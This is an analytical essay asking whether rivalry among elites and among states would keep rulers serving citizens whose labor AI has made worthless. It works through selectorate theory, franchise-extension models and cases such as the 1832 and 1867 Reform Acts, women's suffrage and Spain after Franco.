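# Competition between states and between elites as protection for citizens whose labor is no longer needed

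## Why rulers would serve people whose work they do not need

Most governments run schools, build roads, pay pensions and keep some kind of public order for people who individually have little power over them. One common explanation is that rulers need those people. Workers produce the output that governments tax, and they fill armies in wartime. Rulers are worse off when workers strike, dodge taxes or desert. This gives workers labor leverage, which is the influence people have because rulers and employers need their work and could lose it.

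Artificial intelligence has made this old explanation worrying. If machines did most paid work, many people could become economically idle, meaning that their work would add little or nothing to output or tax revenue, whether or not they wished to work. Rulers would then lose one strong reason to look after them, though other reasons might remain. Rulers compete with rivals inside their own country and with other states, and competitors sometimes try to please ordinary people to gain votes, a show of popular support, a good reputation abroad, or residents. Whether they would still do so once they no longer needed people's labor is an open question, and the answer probably depends on the kind of competition.

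### What rulers have needed people for

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments have had reasons to be generous to their citizens because they relied on them for labor, taxes and military service. States that have to compete economically build schools because they want an educated workforce, and states that draw their armies from the general population extend political rights because they want soldiers who are willing to fight. Elections also help keep a government attentive, but Kulveit and colleagues suspect that dependence on citizens matters more. Dependence has this effect even in a dictatorship, which still needs human beings to staff its police.

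AI could cut this dependence at each point. Governments could get their tax revenue from the profits of AI systems, and would then lose little by neglecting their citizens' schooling. Surveillance software and autonomous weapons could replace police and soldiers who might have refused an order. Elections could continue, but a government would risk less by ignoring voters or taking away their liberties.

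Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by comparing AI to oil. Many countries rich in oil or minerals have poor populations and bad governments, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that their rulers live on rent, which is income from owning a scarce asset, and so have little need for productive citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to yield such rent on a larger scale. They give two reasons why powerful organizations care about ordinary people: people bring a return on investment through taxes or profits, and they affect who holds power by voting or threatening revolt. Labor-replacing AI would remove the return on investment. Its effect on people's influence over who holds power is much less clear, and the case for competition depends almost entirely on that effect.

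Oil states have a mixed record of serving their citizens. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 a head per year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each one autocrat had held power since the 1970s. In Oman child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Neither ruler relied mainly on his subjects' work for income, so a need for labor does not easily explain the gap. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that some oil-rich rulers, including Oman's, faced credible threats of revolt and bought people off with welfare. Norway, by contrast, had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per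 person.

Drago and Laine do not find Oman reassuring, because a regime that gave in to a threat can return to repression once the threat fades. They also expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to let a state detect and defeat nearly any uprising. This forecast about policing could be wrong even if the forecast about labor is right. The oil comparison is, if anything, too optimistic, because oil states still hire human soldiers, clerks and police. Their history is evidence about rulers who do not need their citizens' taxes, but no ruler has yet been able to do without people altogether.

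### Employment at the end of 2026

Mass joblessness has not arrived. The employment rate across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reached a record 70.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to WAM's *OECD employment, labour force participation rates at record highs in Q2 2026* (2026). Unemployment there was 5.0 percent in September, close to the record low of 4.8 percent, according to allAfrica's *Le taux de chômage stable à 5.0 % en septembre 2026* (2026). The American unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent in November, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). That rate makes the American labor market look slightly stronger than it is, because employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and the rate has come down over the year as the workforce has shrunk. Still, employers had 1.09 openings for every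 unemployed person in October.

Unemployment among 15- to 24-year-olds in the OECD rose to 11.5 percent in September, its highest level of the year. But in its annual employment report, the OECD found no significant effect of AI on this group so far, according to The Corner's *Labour markets in OECD countries remain strong* (2026).

Government support for people who do not work today is no guide to how a government would behave if hardly anyone had ever held a useful job. About 105 million Americans aged 16 and over were outside the labor force in October, against 163.6 million with jobs, and only 6.0 million of the 105 million wanted a job, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Many are retired, studying, ill or caring for relatives, and plenty of them receive public pensions or health care. But retired people paid taxes for decades, students will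 pay them later, and people with jobs are paying them now.

The question, then, is what rulers would do if labor lost its value. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia draws about 75 percent of its revenue from oil. A rich country that began to depend on AI companies for revenue the way Saudi Arabia depends on oil would be getting close to that condition.

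### Rivals at home and rivals abroad

Competition can occur within a state's elite or between states. The elite, the people who control government, armed force or large capital, rarely agree about everything, and they split into factions with their own interests. A losing faction may look for allies outside the elite, and ordinary people are the largest group available. Some models of how the vote spread are based on this idea. States compete with each other for security, prestige, residents and capital. This can lead a government to improve its schools to keep up with a neighbor, but it can also push a government to sacrifice welfare for strength.

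The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to bad treatment, exit and voice. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes shops, a worker quits or a citizen emigrates. Voice means staying and complaining, whether by letter or by riot. Exit hurts only a ruler who wanted the person to stay, and it requires another country that will let the person in. Voice works only if someone who hears the complaint stands to gain from it, such as a rival faction. Competition among states therefore tends to make exit more effective, and competition among factions tends to do the same for voice. This pairing is only approximate, since a government that wants to look good abroad may answer complaints from people who could never leave.

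Both responses currently get much of their force from labor. Drago and Laine give the example of technology companies, which offer their engineers free meals and laundry because a competitor would gladly hire them away. They add that countries admit immigrants mainly for the economic benefit, and they therefore expect fewer chances to migrate once human work is worth little. Strikes have the same weakness. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an online essay, argues that strikes get their power from stopping output, so a strike that stops little output has little power.

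A vote counts the same whether the voter is a surgeon or has never had a job, so a leader's incentive to serve people whose work is not needed depends heavily on how many voters the leader has to please.

### How many supporters a leader has to keep

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) built a theory around that number in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. They call the supporters a leader must keep to stay in power the winning coalition, of size W. Its members come from the selectorate, a larger group of size S that includes everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put W at half of S in a country with a directly elected president. It is a quarter of S in a British-style parliamentary system, where a leader needs only half the voters in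 half the districts. In a military junta, W may be a handful of officers.

A leader can reward supporters with public goods, such as clean water or disease control, which reach everyone, or with targeted transfers, which are money or favors given only to chosen people. Suppose the leader of a country of 10,000 citizens has a budget of 1,000, which can buy either clean water worth 5 to every citizen or a gift of 1,000/W for each of W supporters. Supporters prefer the gifts when 1,000/W is greater than 5, which means when W is below 200. Ten supporters would get 100 each, so they prefer the gifts, while a thousand supporters would get only 1 each, so they prefer the water. In both cases the water is worth 50,000 to the whole country, fifty times its cost, but this total does not affect the choice.

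If a ruler depends on a coalition of 1,000 people in a population of 10,000, the coalition is too big to bribe, so the ruler provides clean water instead. The other 9,000 citizens get the water too, whether or not any of them works.

Labor does enter through the budget. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that goods such as education, transport and open communication make people more productive, which raises tax revenue. If the public good brings back 600 in taxes and the leader shares this among the W supporters, each supporter now compares 1,000/W from gifts with 5 + 600/W from the public good, and prefers the gifts only when W is below 80.

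| Supporters (W) | Gift to each | Public good, no tax return | Public good, 600 back in taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 65 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 | 5.6 |

A leader with 100 supporters provides the public good while citizens' work yields revenue, and switches to gifts when it no longer does. A leader with 10 supporters hands out gifts in either case, and a leader with 1,000 provides the public good in either case. By this arithmetic, losing the leverage of their labor would hurt citizens most in regimes with medium-sized coalitions. Large democracies would still provide the public good, as long as they remained so.

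In selectorate theory, leaders always want a smaller coalition of supporters, because fewer supporters cost less to keep. Members of a small coalition also resist newcomers, who reduce each member's share of the leader's gifts. Beyond a certain size, however, members gain from further growth, because the leader has to work harder for all of them. A mass democracy therefore contains many people with an interest in keeping it democratic.

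The source of revenue also affects whether they could defend it. A leader who fears a revolt can give people more, or can restrict the press, assembly and whatever else lets them organize. Restriction also damages the economy, which reduces the revenue of a leader who relies on taxes but does little harm to one who relies on oil or foreign aid. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe such revenue as essentially labor-free, and in their statistical tests, leaders who had it were the best equipped to survive revolutionary threats. Rent from AI systems would also be essentially labor-free.

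The right to vote also gives citizens less protection than it appears to if the coalition is small. A supporter who deserts to a challenger may find no place in the challenger's eventual coalition. The chance of getting one is roughly W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With 100 places, that chance is one in two if the selectorate is 200 people, but one in a thousand if it is 100,000. With such long odds, supporters stay loyal and the leader can keep more of the budget. Extending the franchise without enlarging the coalition would therefore make the leader safer. Many autocracies have universal suffrage on paper, but their leaders need the support of only a few dozen people.

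The theory is an incomplete guide to the future of economically idle people, who would need an income above all. A large coalition protects citizens better against bad water than against poverty, because money is not a public good. After paying for clean water, a coalition of 5,001 citizens out of 10,000 could vote itself the rest of the budget and leave the other 4,999 with none of it. The model also assumes that all supporters have the same tastes and the same political weight, although a general and a nurse differ in both.

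### Three questions about any kind of competition

To find out whether some form of competition would protect people who had lost their labor leverage, one can ask of it:

1. What do the competitors want?
2. Why can ordinary people supply it?
3. Would they still supply it if their labor were worthless?

States at war have needed ordinary people as soldiers because armies required great numbers of men who were willing to fight. If autonomous weapons did the fighting, states would no longer need ordinary people for this, and any rights those people had won through military service would need some other support.

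It is harder to judge whether elections would protect people whose labor is no longer needed. Parties want votes, and the law gives every adult citizen one whether or not they work, so these people seem to still have something parties want. But someone has to hold a government to that law when it would rather cancel the election, and in the past this has often been people who could strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders to shoot. Governments may therefore have respected the vote partly because they needed people's labor.

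## Why elites extended the vote: fear of revolution or rivalry among themselves

In England before 1832, at most 3 percent of the population could vote. The rest had no legal say in who taxed them or in government spending. Over the following century, Parliament gave the vote to almost every adult, and most Western European countries did the same.

Economists and historians disagree about why elites extended the vote. If they did so because they feared revolution, the vote has depended on ordinary people's ability to threaten them, and it may be less secure once that ability is gone. If factions of the elite expected to gain from a larger electorate, ordinary people may not have needed to threaten anyone.

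### Why a frightened elite might offer the vote instead of money

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that an elite often cannot buy peace by paying off the poor while they are angry, because the poor do not believe the payments will continue. Such payments would let the elite keep its power, whereas extending the vote looks expensive because a poor majority can then tax the rich every year.

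In their model, a share λ of the population is poor and the rest are a rich elite, which starts out in power. Each poor person owns capital h^p and each rich person owns h^r, where capital includes land, machines and skills. Average capital per person is H. The poor can revolt, and by assumption they always win, but the fighting destroys part of the country's capital. The poor then divide the surviving share, μ, among themselves.

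Income is proportional to capital, which is h^p for a poor person who stays quiet and receives no help, and μH/λ for one who revolts. A poor person therefore gains by revolting when μ is greater than λh^p/H.

Suppose that 90 percent of people are poor and own 1 unit of capital each, while the rich own 11 each. Average capital is 2, so the poor gain from a revolt if more than 0.9/2, or 45 percent, of the capital survives it. If the rich own 101 units each, average capital is 11 and the threshold falls to about 8 percent. The poor would then gain even from a revolt that destroyed 90 percent of the capital.

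In most years the poor are too disorganized to revolt successfully. The probability that they could succeed in any given year is q. In the first society, suppose the elite can tax at most half of all income before people move their work out of the tax collector's reach. If it shares the proceeds equally, a poor person's income rises from 1 to 1.5. Suppose also that a revolt this year would preserve 60 percent of the capital, which would give each poor person about 1.33 a year from then on.

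The elite's offer of 1.5 is better than the 1.33 the poor would get by revolting, but the elite will stop paying once the danger has passed. If dangerous years come one year in ten, the poor can expect 1.5 now and an average of 1.05 a year afterwards, so they do better to revolt while they can. Extending the vote solves the elite's problem because a poor majority can then set the tax itself and collect 1.5 every year. Each rich person ends up with 6.5 instead of 11, but a revolution would have left them with nothing.

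If the poor could threaten revolt in nine years out of ten, they could expect transfers averaging up to 1.45 a year, and the elite could keep its power by paying them. With these numbers, and with people valuing next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, the elite has to offer the vote if threats occur in fewer than about 63 percent of years, but can rely on transfers if threats are more frequent.

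The model therefore predicts that elites may give pensions to a well-organized working class but the vote to a weaker one. Acemoglu and Robinson see this pattern in Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Otto von Bismarck's government introduced social insurance, but a small Prussian oligarchy kept power. Men over 25 could vote after 1870, but parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled voting in the countryside. Britain and France had weaker workers' movements and democratized earlier. South Korea and Taiwan redistributed farmland around 1950, when their governments feared communist revolution, and became democracies only decades later.

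Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that nobody can take the vote back. They admit that coups happen, but argue that it is hard to exclude people once they have the vote and have formed parties. France fits this assumption poorly. It introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and had a coup the year after. If an elite can take the vote back when there is no unrest, the vote is no better a guarantee than a transfer.

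### What AI could do to the threat of revolt

This condition for revolt does not depend directly on labor leverage. The poor are dangerous because there are many of them and they have little to lose. They would have even less to lose if machines made human skills worthless. In the first society, cutting a poor person's capital from 1 to 0.1 would lower the threshold from 0.45 to about 0.08, about as much as making the rich nine times richer would.

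Automated surveillance and weapons would have the opposite effect, making revolt more destructive or more likely to fail. If a revolt had a 2 percent chance of success and failure ruined everyone who took part, it would not be worth trying in any of these societies, even if a successful revolt destroyed nothing. An elite this safe every year would not need to offer money or the vote. Drago and Laine's forecast that AI will let states defeat nearly any uprising implies this outcome.

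Less effective surveillance might make dangerous years rarer without eliminating them. By the model's logic, this would make extension of the vote more likely, because the poor would have even less reason to trust promises of future transfers. In the rare year when they managed to organize, the elite would have to offer something permanent. Relying on this would be unwise, since the same surveillance could help the elite take the vote back later.

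Revolutionary threats have also depended on labor more in practice than in the model. When the German elite accepted democracy in 1918 and 1919, army units were in revolt. In Sweden, a demonstration strike preceded the 1909 reform, and worker protests preceded the 1918 reform. An elite with automated factories and an automated army would have had less to fear from soldiers or workers.

### Riots, revolutions and the Reform Act of 1832

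The economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found that European countries tended to extend the vote after revolutions in neighboring countries between 1820 and 1938. They studied neighbors' revolutions because nobody can measure an elite's fear directly, and riots at home may result from people already expecting reform. A government would hear about a revolution in a neighboring country, but its own plans for reform were unlikely to have caused it. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats triggered democratic reforms in Africa too.

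The most detailed test comes from England, where farm laborers began burning haystacks and smashing threshing machines in 1830 to protest low wages and unemployment. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) mapped 2,818 of these protests, known as the Swing riots, and counted how many took place within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. The riots peaked between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831. The second election was in effect a referendum on a bill to extend the vote, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed.

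Places with more riots nearby swung further toward pro-reform candidates. By Aidt and Franck's lowest estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains between the two elections; by their other methods, the riots explain all of them. One of these methods uses travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent to help predict how many riots a place had, because the riots spread along the roads from there. The riots do not predict the results of the 1830 election, as they should if they had simply broken out in areas that already favored reform.

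Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from the voters. The bill had survived a vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied how each member voted and found that rural riots had no influence on the vote. Violence in towns had some, but petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more. Self-interest also played a part, since members from counties that would gain seats were more likely to support the bill. Because the majority was a single vote, the bill would probably have failed without these influences. The prime minister, Earl Grey, did talk about revolution, telling the House of Lords in November 1830 that he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow."

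The Reform Act of 1832 did not give the rioters the vote. It raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent, and most of the new voters were middle-class householders and better-off tenant farmers. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model poorly. In the model, an extension that leaves the poor a minority of voters does not commit anyone to helping them, so it should not have calmed people who were ready to revolt.

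Perhaps the government wanted to win over the middle class before it could join forces with the laborers, as some historians argue. That would explain both the fear and the choice of new voters. It is also a discouraging precedent for people whose work machines have replaced, because the laborers who smashed the threshing machines frightened voters into supporting reform, but it was the middle class that gained the vote.

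### Why voters might want more voters

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, show that an elite can gain by sharing the vote even if it faces no threat. Their argument depends on the same choice between public goods and targeted transfers that appears in selectorate theory.

Suppose every citizen has 1 unit of money. A government can tax all of it and either provide a public good worth G to each citizen or give the money to chosen voters. Two parties compete, and the second makes its promises after hearing those of the first. Let G be 3, and let half of the citizens have the vote.

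If the first party promises the public good, the second can beat it by promising slightly more than 3 to just under a third of the population, all of them voters. Since only half of the population votes, this wins almost two thirds of the votes. The remaining voters and everyone without a vote pay their taxes and get nothing.

If everyone can vote, the same promise wins only a third of the votes, so the second party promises the public good too. Every member of the old electorate then gets 3. The third who used to get nothing are much better off, and the rest are as well off as before. Any voter who was unsure of being among the favored two thirds would therefore prefer to let everyone vote.

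A small elite would find extending the vote much less attractive. If a share e of the citizens has the vote, a party can use transfers to give G to a fraction 1/(eG) of the voters, which is a majority if G is less than 2/e. If G is higher, the parties will promise the public good without any reform. If G is less than 1/e, the voters would rather divide the money among themselves and get 1/e each. So the elite gains from extending the vote only if G is between 1/e and 2/e. G must also be greater than 2, because otherwise a party could still win a majority with transfers after everyone had the vote.

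| Share of citizens with the vote | Values of G at which the elite gains by extending it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2 to 2.5 |
| 50% | 2 to 4 |
| 10% | 10 to 20 |
| 3% | 33 to 67 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 to 2,000 |

If only 3 percent of people could vote, a public good would have to be worth at least 33 times its cost to win their support. If one person in a thousand held all political power, perhaps by controlling the country's AI systems, it would have to be worth at least a thousand times its cost. Few public goods are worth that much, though stopping a deadly epidemic might be.

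In Lizzeri and Persico's full, more realistic model, some of the elite lose from extending the vote. Voters have party loyalties, and the parties spend their favors on the voters easiest to win over. More loyal voters get little, so they want the government to spend less on favors and more on public goods. When the public good is valuable enough, these neglected voters are a majority of the elite, and they support extending the vote.

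When no public good is worth having, the whole elite opposes extending the vote, because new voters would only mean more people sharing the money. An elite that wanted better public goods might therefore extend the vote to economically idle people, but it would not do so to pay them an income.

### Sewers, cholera and poor relief

British cities in the 1830s badly needed public goods. Bradford's population had grown by 78 percent in the 1820s and Manchester's by 47 percent, and their water supplies and drains were inadequate. Life expectancy in large provincial cities was 29 years, more than ten years below the national figure. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832 and another 62,000 in 1848 and 1849. The disease also spread beyond the slums. William Farr, a government statistician, warned in 1838 that epidemics from London's poor east end "travel to the west and prove fatal."

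City governments did little about this. Before 1835 small cliques ran many of them, often choosing their own successors, and a royal commission found that they frequently spent public money on feasts and on salaries for unimportant officials. Reformers blamed the narrow franchise. In 1822 Lord John Russell, who later became prime minister, compared how members of Parliament from different boroughs had voted on projects he considered wasteful. Among members from boroughs with fewer than 500 inhabitants, 19 had voted for the projects and 1 against. Among those from boroughs with more than 5,000, 47 had voted for them and 66 against. Russell was not a neutral judge of waste, but his comparison shows that at least one leading reformer thought about the vote much as Lizzeri and Persico describe.

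Public spending changed as we would expect if rivalry among elites led to the reforms. Local governments accounted for 17 percent of all government spending in 1790 and 41 percent in 1890. Much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Local authorities asked for £11 million in subsidized loans for sanitation between 1848 and 1870, and for £84 million between 1871 and 1897, after laborers in the towns had gained the vote. Meanwhile, spending on poor relief fell from 2 percent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 percent for most of the rest of the century. Growing cities would have needed sewers under any franchise, so the reforms may not have caused all of the increase in local spending. But these figures give little sign that elites were buying off the poor with money.

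Acemoglu and Robinson emphasize that taxes later rose, from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927, and that a Liberal government introduced state pensions and health and unemployment insurance between 1906 and 1914. Income inequality had already begun to fall. By one estimate, the Gini coefficient (0 when all incomes are equal) dropped from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. Part of that fall came from an increase in the number of skilled workers, which would not help people whose skills had lost their value. The timing suggests that redistribution followed the vote, but only after about forty years.

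The new sewers did not depend on workers' bargaining power. A middle-class family had reason to want drains in poor districts whether or not the people there had jobs, because cholera could spread from those districts to its own. It would have had less reason if it could have lived far away with its own water supply. The share of ten-year-olds in Britain who went to school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent by 1900. Lizzeri and Persico suggest that industrialists, by contrast, supported public education because they wanted better-educated workers. An industrialist who used machines instead of workers would not have that reason.

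Parliament treated poor relief differently from sewers. In the early nineteenth century, many parishes set relief at open meetings, where crowds of poor people could vote to increase it. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 put relief under new local boards and gave wealthier property owners up to six votes each in board elections. Owners who lived elsewhere could vote too, and any large increase in taxes needed the consent of two thirds of the property owners. Parliament thus gave the rich more control over payments to the poor two years after it widened the vote in parliamentary elections and one year before it did the same for city governments.

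For most of the age of reform, British people who received poor relief could not vote in parliamentary or city elections. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 ended this rule, although Lizzeri and Persico give the date as 1917. If a country had such a rule when machines took over most paid work, most of its citizens would lose the vote just as they came to depend on the state.

### The parties outbid each other in 1867

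Party rivalry had its clearest effect in the Second Reform Act. In 1866 a Liberal government proposed letting more men vote. The Conservatives, led in the House of Commons by Benjamin Disraeli, joined with right-wing Liberals to defeat the plan, and the government fell. Lord Derby then formed a Conservative government with 290 seats against 360. Disraeli proposed a smaller reform, realized it could not pass, and ended up carrying one more radical than the Liberal plan he had opposed. The electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and working-class men became a majority in every urban constituency.

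The historian Gertrude Himmelfarb saw this as a contest for political advantage. Acemoglu and Robinson disagree, pointing out that the Conservatives lost the next election, in 1868, and that the Act had enlarged the electorate by 145 percent in the boroughs but only 45 percent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong. They also note that riots had broken out in London's Hyde Park in July 1866. In their view, both parties thought some reform was inevitable and fought over the details. Disraeli's real success was to limit how many seats moved from the counties to the towns.

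This is a good argument, but a party that loses an election may still have been trying to win it. An early draft of the 1832 study, Aidt and Franck's *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, describes two other studies that also count against fear of revolution as the reason for the 1867 reform. In the first, Samuel Berlinski and Torun Dewan compared constituencies where the electorate had grown by different amounts, and found that the reform did not cause the Liberals' later success. Disraeli's Act may therefore have hurt his party less than the 1868 result suggests. In the second, John Turner and Wenwen Zhan found that share prices on the London stock market reacted badly to the bill. If investors had believed that it would prevent a revolution, prices should have risen.

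Fear of revolution and rivalry among elites probably both mattered. In the 1850s, when there was little unrest, Parliament showed no interest in reform, so pressure from outside helps explain why it returned to the subject. But that pressure does not explain why Disraeli went further than the Liberals had. His party lacked a majority in the House of Commons, so he needed Liberal votes to pass any bill.

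Humberto Llavador and Robert Oxoby have modeled a similar strategy. In their theory, a party in power can change who votes, and so change the middle voter, who decides on taxes. A party of industrialists might enfranchise factory workers but not farm laborers, because factory workers' jobs give them a shared interest with their employers in industrial growth. People without jobs would be less useful to the party.

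In Sayantan Ghosal and Eugenio Proto's model, two elites do not know which of them will be stronger in the future, and without democracy the stronger one will take everything. If ordinary people can vote and organize, they will side with the weaker elite, and the two elites will share more equally. Elites that are worried enough about losing will therefore agree to democracy in advance as insurance. Ordinary people matter only for the strength they add to a coalition, which they would still add if nobody needed their work. But the two elites must be uncertain about who will win, and one that already had a secure lead in military AI might not want the insurance.

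### Votes for women

Women's suffrage is better evidence that people can gain the vote without threatening revolution. Some British suffragettes bombed railway stations and a house belonging to the politician David Lloyd George, but Acemoglu and Robinson do not think they posed a serious threat of revolution. They attribute votes for British women, which came in 1918 and 1928, mostly to changing social values. They reject the same explanation for poor men, because the ideas of Rousseau and Thomas Paine had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, long before Germany or Sweden democratized. They also point out that giving women the vote redistributed little money from rich to poor.

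The political scientist Adam Przeworski similarly found, in his worldwide history of voting rights, that poorer men generally won the vote through unrest. But he reached a different conclusion about women. Once poorer men could vote, parties competed for their support and came to treat women's suffrage as a way of winning elections.

Dawn Teele, also a political scientist, found this kind of calculation in Britain, France and the United States. Politicians were most likely to support women's suffrage when they faced strong competition and expected women to vote for them. In Britain, the main organization of peaceful suffragists began supporting Labour candidates in 1912, which gave Labour a reason to help it. In France, the Radical party feared that Catholic women would vote for conservatives, and its senators blocked reform between the wars. French women first voted in 1945. In the American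 West, where women gained the vote early, party competition was often intense, though some territories also hoped that women's suffrage would attract settlers. Teele thinks that women also had to organize, partly to convince politicians that they would vote as a group.

Lizzeri and Persico cite American research on women's suffrage. One study found that states with a smaller proportion of women gave them the vote earlier, which makes sense if existing voters worried about sharing government favors with many newcomers. Another found that women's suffrage led to more spending on public goods.

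Parties wanted women's votes, and those votes would have been worth just as much if women had done no paid work. This is encouraging for people whose labor is no longer needed. But women belonged to rich and poor families alike, so the rich could share the vote with them without expecting much higher taxes. People who had lost their work to machines would need a large and permanent share of the income from those machines, so the owners would see them more like the paupers of 1834 than the women enfranchised in 1918.

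Citizens whose labor is no longer needed would have one advantage over both groups, because in a democracy they would already have the vote. A party that wanted to take it away would have to overcome a rival that was counting on their support.

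## Splits inside authoritarian regimes

Even without an opposition party that needs people's votes, a dictatorship has members who disagree about how to keep power, and some of them may look for allies outside the regime. Many political scientists think dictatorships usually begin to end this way, though what ordinary people gain varies widely.

### Softliners and hardliners

*Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (O'Donnell and Schmitter, 1986) divides the members of authoritarian regimes into hardliners and softliners. Hardliners want the dictatorship to continue, some because they think democracy is a disease and others because they want to keep their jobs. Softliners may have been just as willing to use repression at first, but they come to believe that the regime will eventually need some kind of election to justify itself, and that it should restore some freedoms before then.

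Dictators who took power after 1945 were especially vulnerable to this argument. Fascists between the wars had presented dictatorship as a permanent and superior form of government. Later dictators mostly promised democracy eventually, so even their supporters could ask when it would come.

O'Donnell and Schmitter claim that every transition begins as a direct or indirect result of an important division inside the regime. In Spain and Brazil, senior figures decided to open the regime while the opposition was still weak. In Portugal, middle-ranking officers overthrew the government in 1974, and popular protest then pushed them toward full democracy. Greece, Peru and Argentina had stronger civilian oppositions, but softliners there still had to win control of key posts in the government and army before they could act.

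This claim is hard to test. Nearly every government has internal disagreements, so a historian who looks for a split before a transition will usually find one, and most of the remaining transitions can be said to result "indirectly" from a split. A count of the regimes that split and survived would help.

Softliners also tend to get their way in a crisis, when the regime's members are easier to persuade but less able to control what follows an opening. The regime could best control an opening when the economy is growing and the government is popular, but its members then see little reason to take the risk.

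### Why a dictatorship would open at all

In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski described the softliners' problem as a game. The softliners move first, and can leave the dictatorship as it is or open it, for example by allowing independent organizations. If they open it, the public can accept the limited freedoms or organize to demand more. If people organize, the softliners must try to repress them or accept democracy.

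The values in this table are only illustrative, but they show how the reasoning works.

| Outcome | Value to softliners | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Limited opening, which the public accepts | 10 | 6 |
| No change | 7 | 3 |
| Successful repression | 5 | 1 |
| Democracy | 4 | 10 |
| Failed repression and violent revolt | 0 | 0 |

Suppose repression would succeed 60 percent of the time. Repression is then worth 3 to the softliners and democracy is worth 4, so they would give in to an organized public. If the public knows this, it will organize. Opening the regime would therefore leave the softliners with 4. They already have 7, so they keep it closed.

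If repression has a 90 percent chance of success, it is worth 4.5 to the softliners, so they would use it. Knowing this, people expect only 0.9 from organizing, so they accept the limited freedoms worth 6. The softliners can open the regime safely, but the result is a milder dictatorship. When everyone knows the odds and each other's preferences, neither case leads to democracy.

A regime can become democratic because softliners misjudge the odds. They open the regime believing repression would work 90 percent of the time, see the size of the crowds, realize the true figure is 60 percent, and give in. It can also become democratic because some softliners hide what they want. A softliner who valued democracy at 9 would gain from opening the regime, but hardliners would try to stop the opening if they knew this.

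In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) looked for both patterns in democratizations since 1800. Depending on how he defined democratization, reformers made concessions and then lost control in 8 to 12 percent of cases, and the regime gave power to secret democrats in 7 to 12 percent.

Limited openings have often ended in renewed repression. Hermansson (1992), in *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, modeled Przeworski's argument as a slightly different game and found that a limited opening was unstable unless the opposition could first commit to restraint. He thinks this explains why earlier reforms in communist countries failed.

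In 1989, after a wave of strikes, Poland's communist government negotiated with Solidarity, an independent trade union. They agreed to reserve 65 percent of the seats in the lower house for the communists and their allies, and to hold free elections for the rest and for a new upper house. Solidarity won every seat it could contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the upper house, and by September Poland had a noncommunist prime minister. The communists had badly misread public opinion. But workers also had leverage through their labor, since the government had agreed to negotiate partly because it needed the strikes to stop.

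### Spain after Franco

Spain is a better example of hidden preferences. Francisco Franco, who had ruled since the civil war of the 1930s, died in November 1975. He had chosen Juan Carlos to succeed him as king and head of state, and in July 1976 Juan Carlos appointed Adolfo Suárez prime minister. Suárez had run the National Movement, the only legal party. Treisman counts both men among leaders who destroyed the system a ruling group had trusted them to preserve, though it is less clear when either decided to do so.

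The regime was already divided. Hardliners in the army and in Franco's largely unelected parliament, the Cortes, wanted to preserve as much of his system as they could, while reformers doubted that it could outlive him. O'Donnell and Schmitter note that business owners, who had done well under Franco, supported change partly because they wanted Spain to join the European Community. Strikes spread in early 1976, and in March police killed five workers in Vitoria. The opposition could disrupt the economy but was too weak to overthrow the government.

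Suárez proposed a parliament elected by all adults. He needed the approval of the Cortes, whose members would lose their seats, and they gave it in November 1976 by 425 votes to 59. Some of them hoped to win seats in the new parliament. Senior officers also believed Suárez had promised them he would not legalize the Communist Party.

Suárez needed the public's votes. The opposition called for a boycott of the December referendum on his reform, but more than three quarters of the electorate took part, and 94 percent of those who voted said yes. He now had a mandate that he did not owe to Franco and could use against the hardliners, and the opposition could see that it would do better to negotiate with him.

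Suárez also needed the public to stay calm, since riots would have given the army an excuse to intervene. In January 1977 far-right gunmen murdered five people at a Madrid law office linked to the Communists. The Communists' supporters responded with a huge, peaceful funeral march, which made it more difficult for hardliners to portray them as a threat to public order. Suárez legalized the party in April, and its leaders accepted the monarchy. In June Suárez's new party came first in a free election with about a third of the vote.

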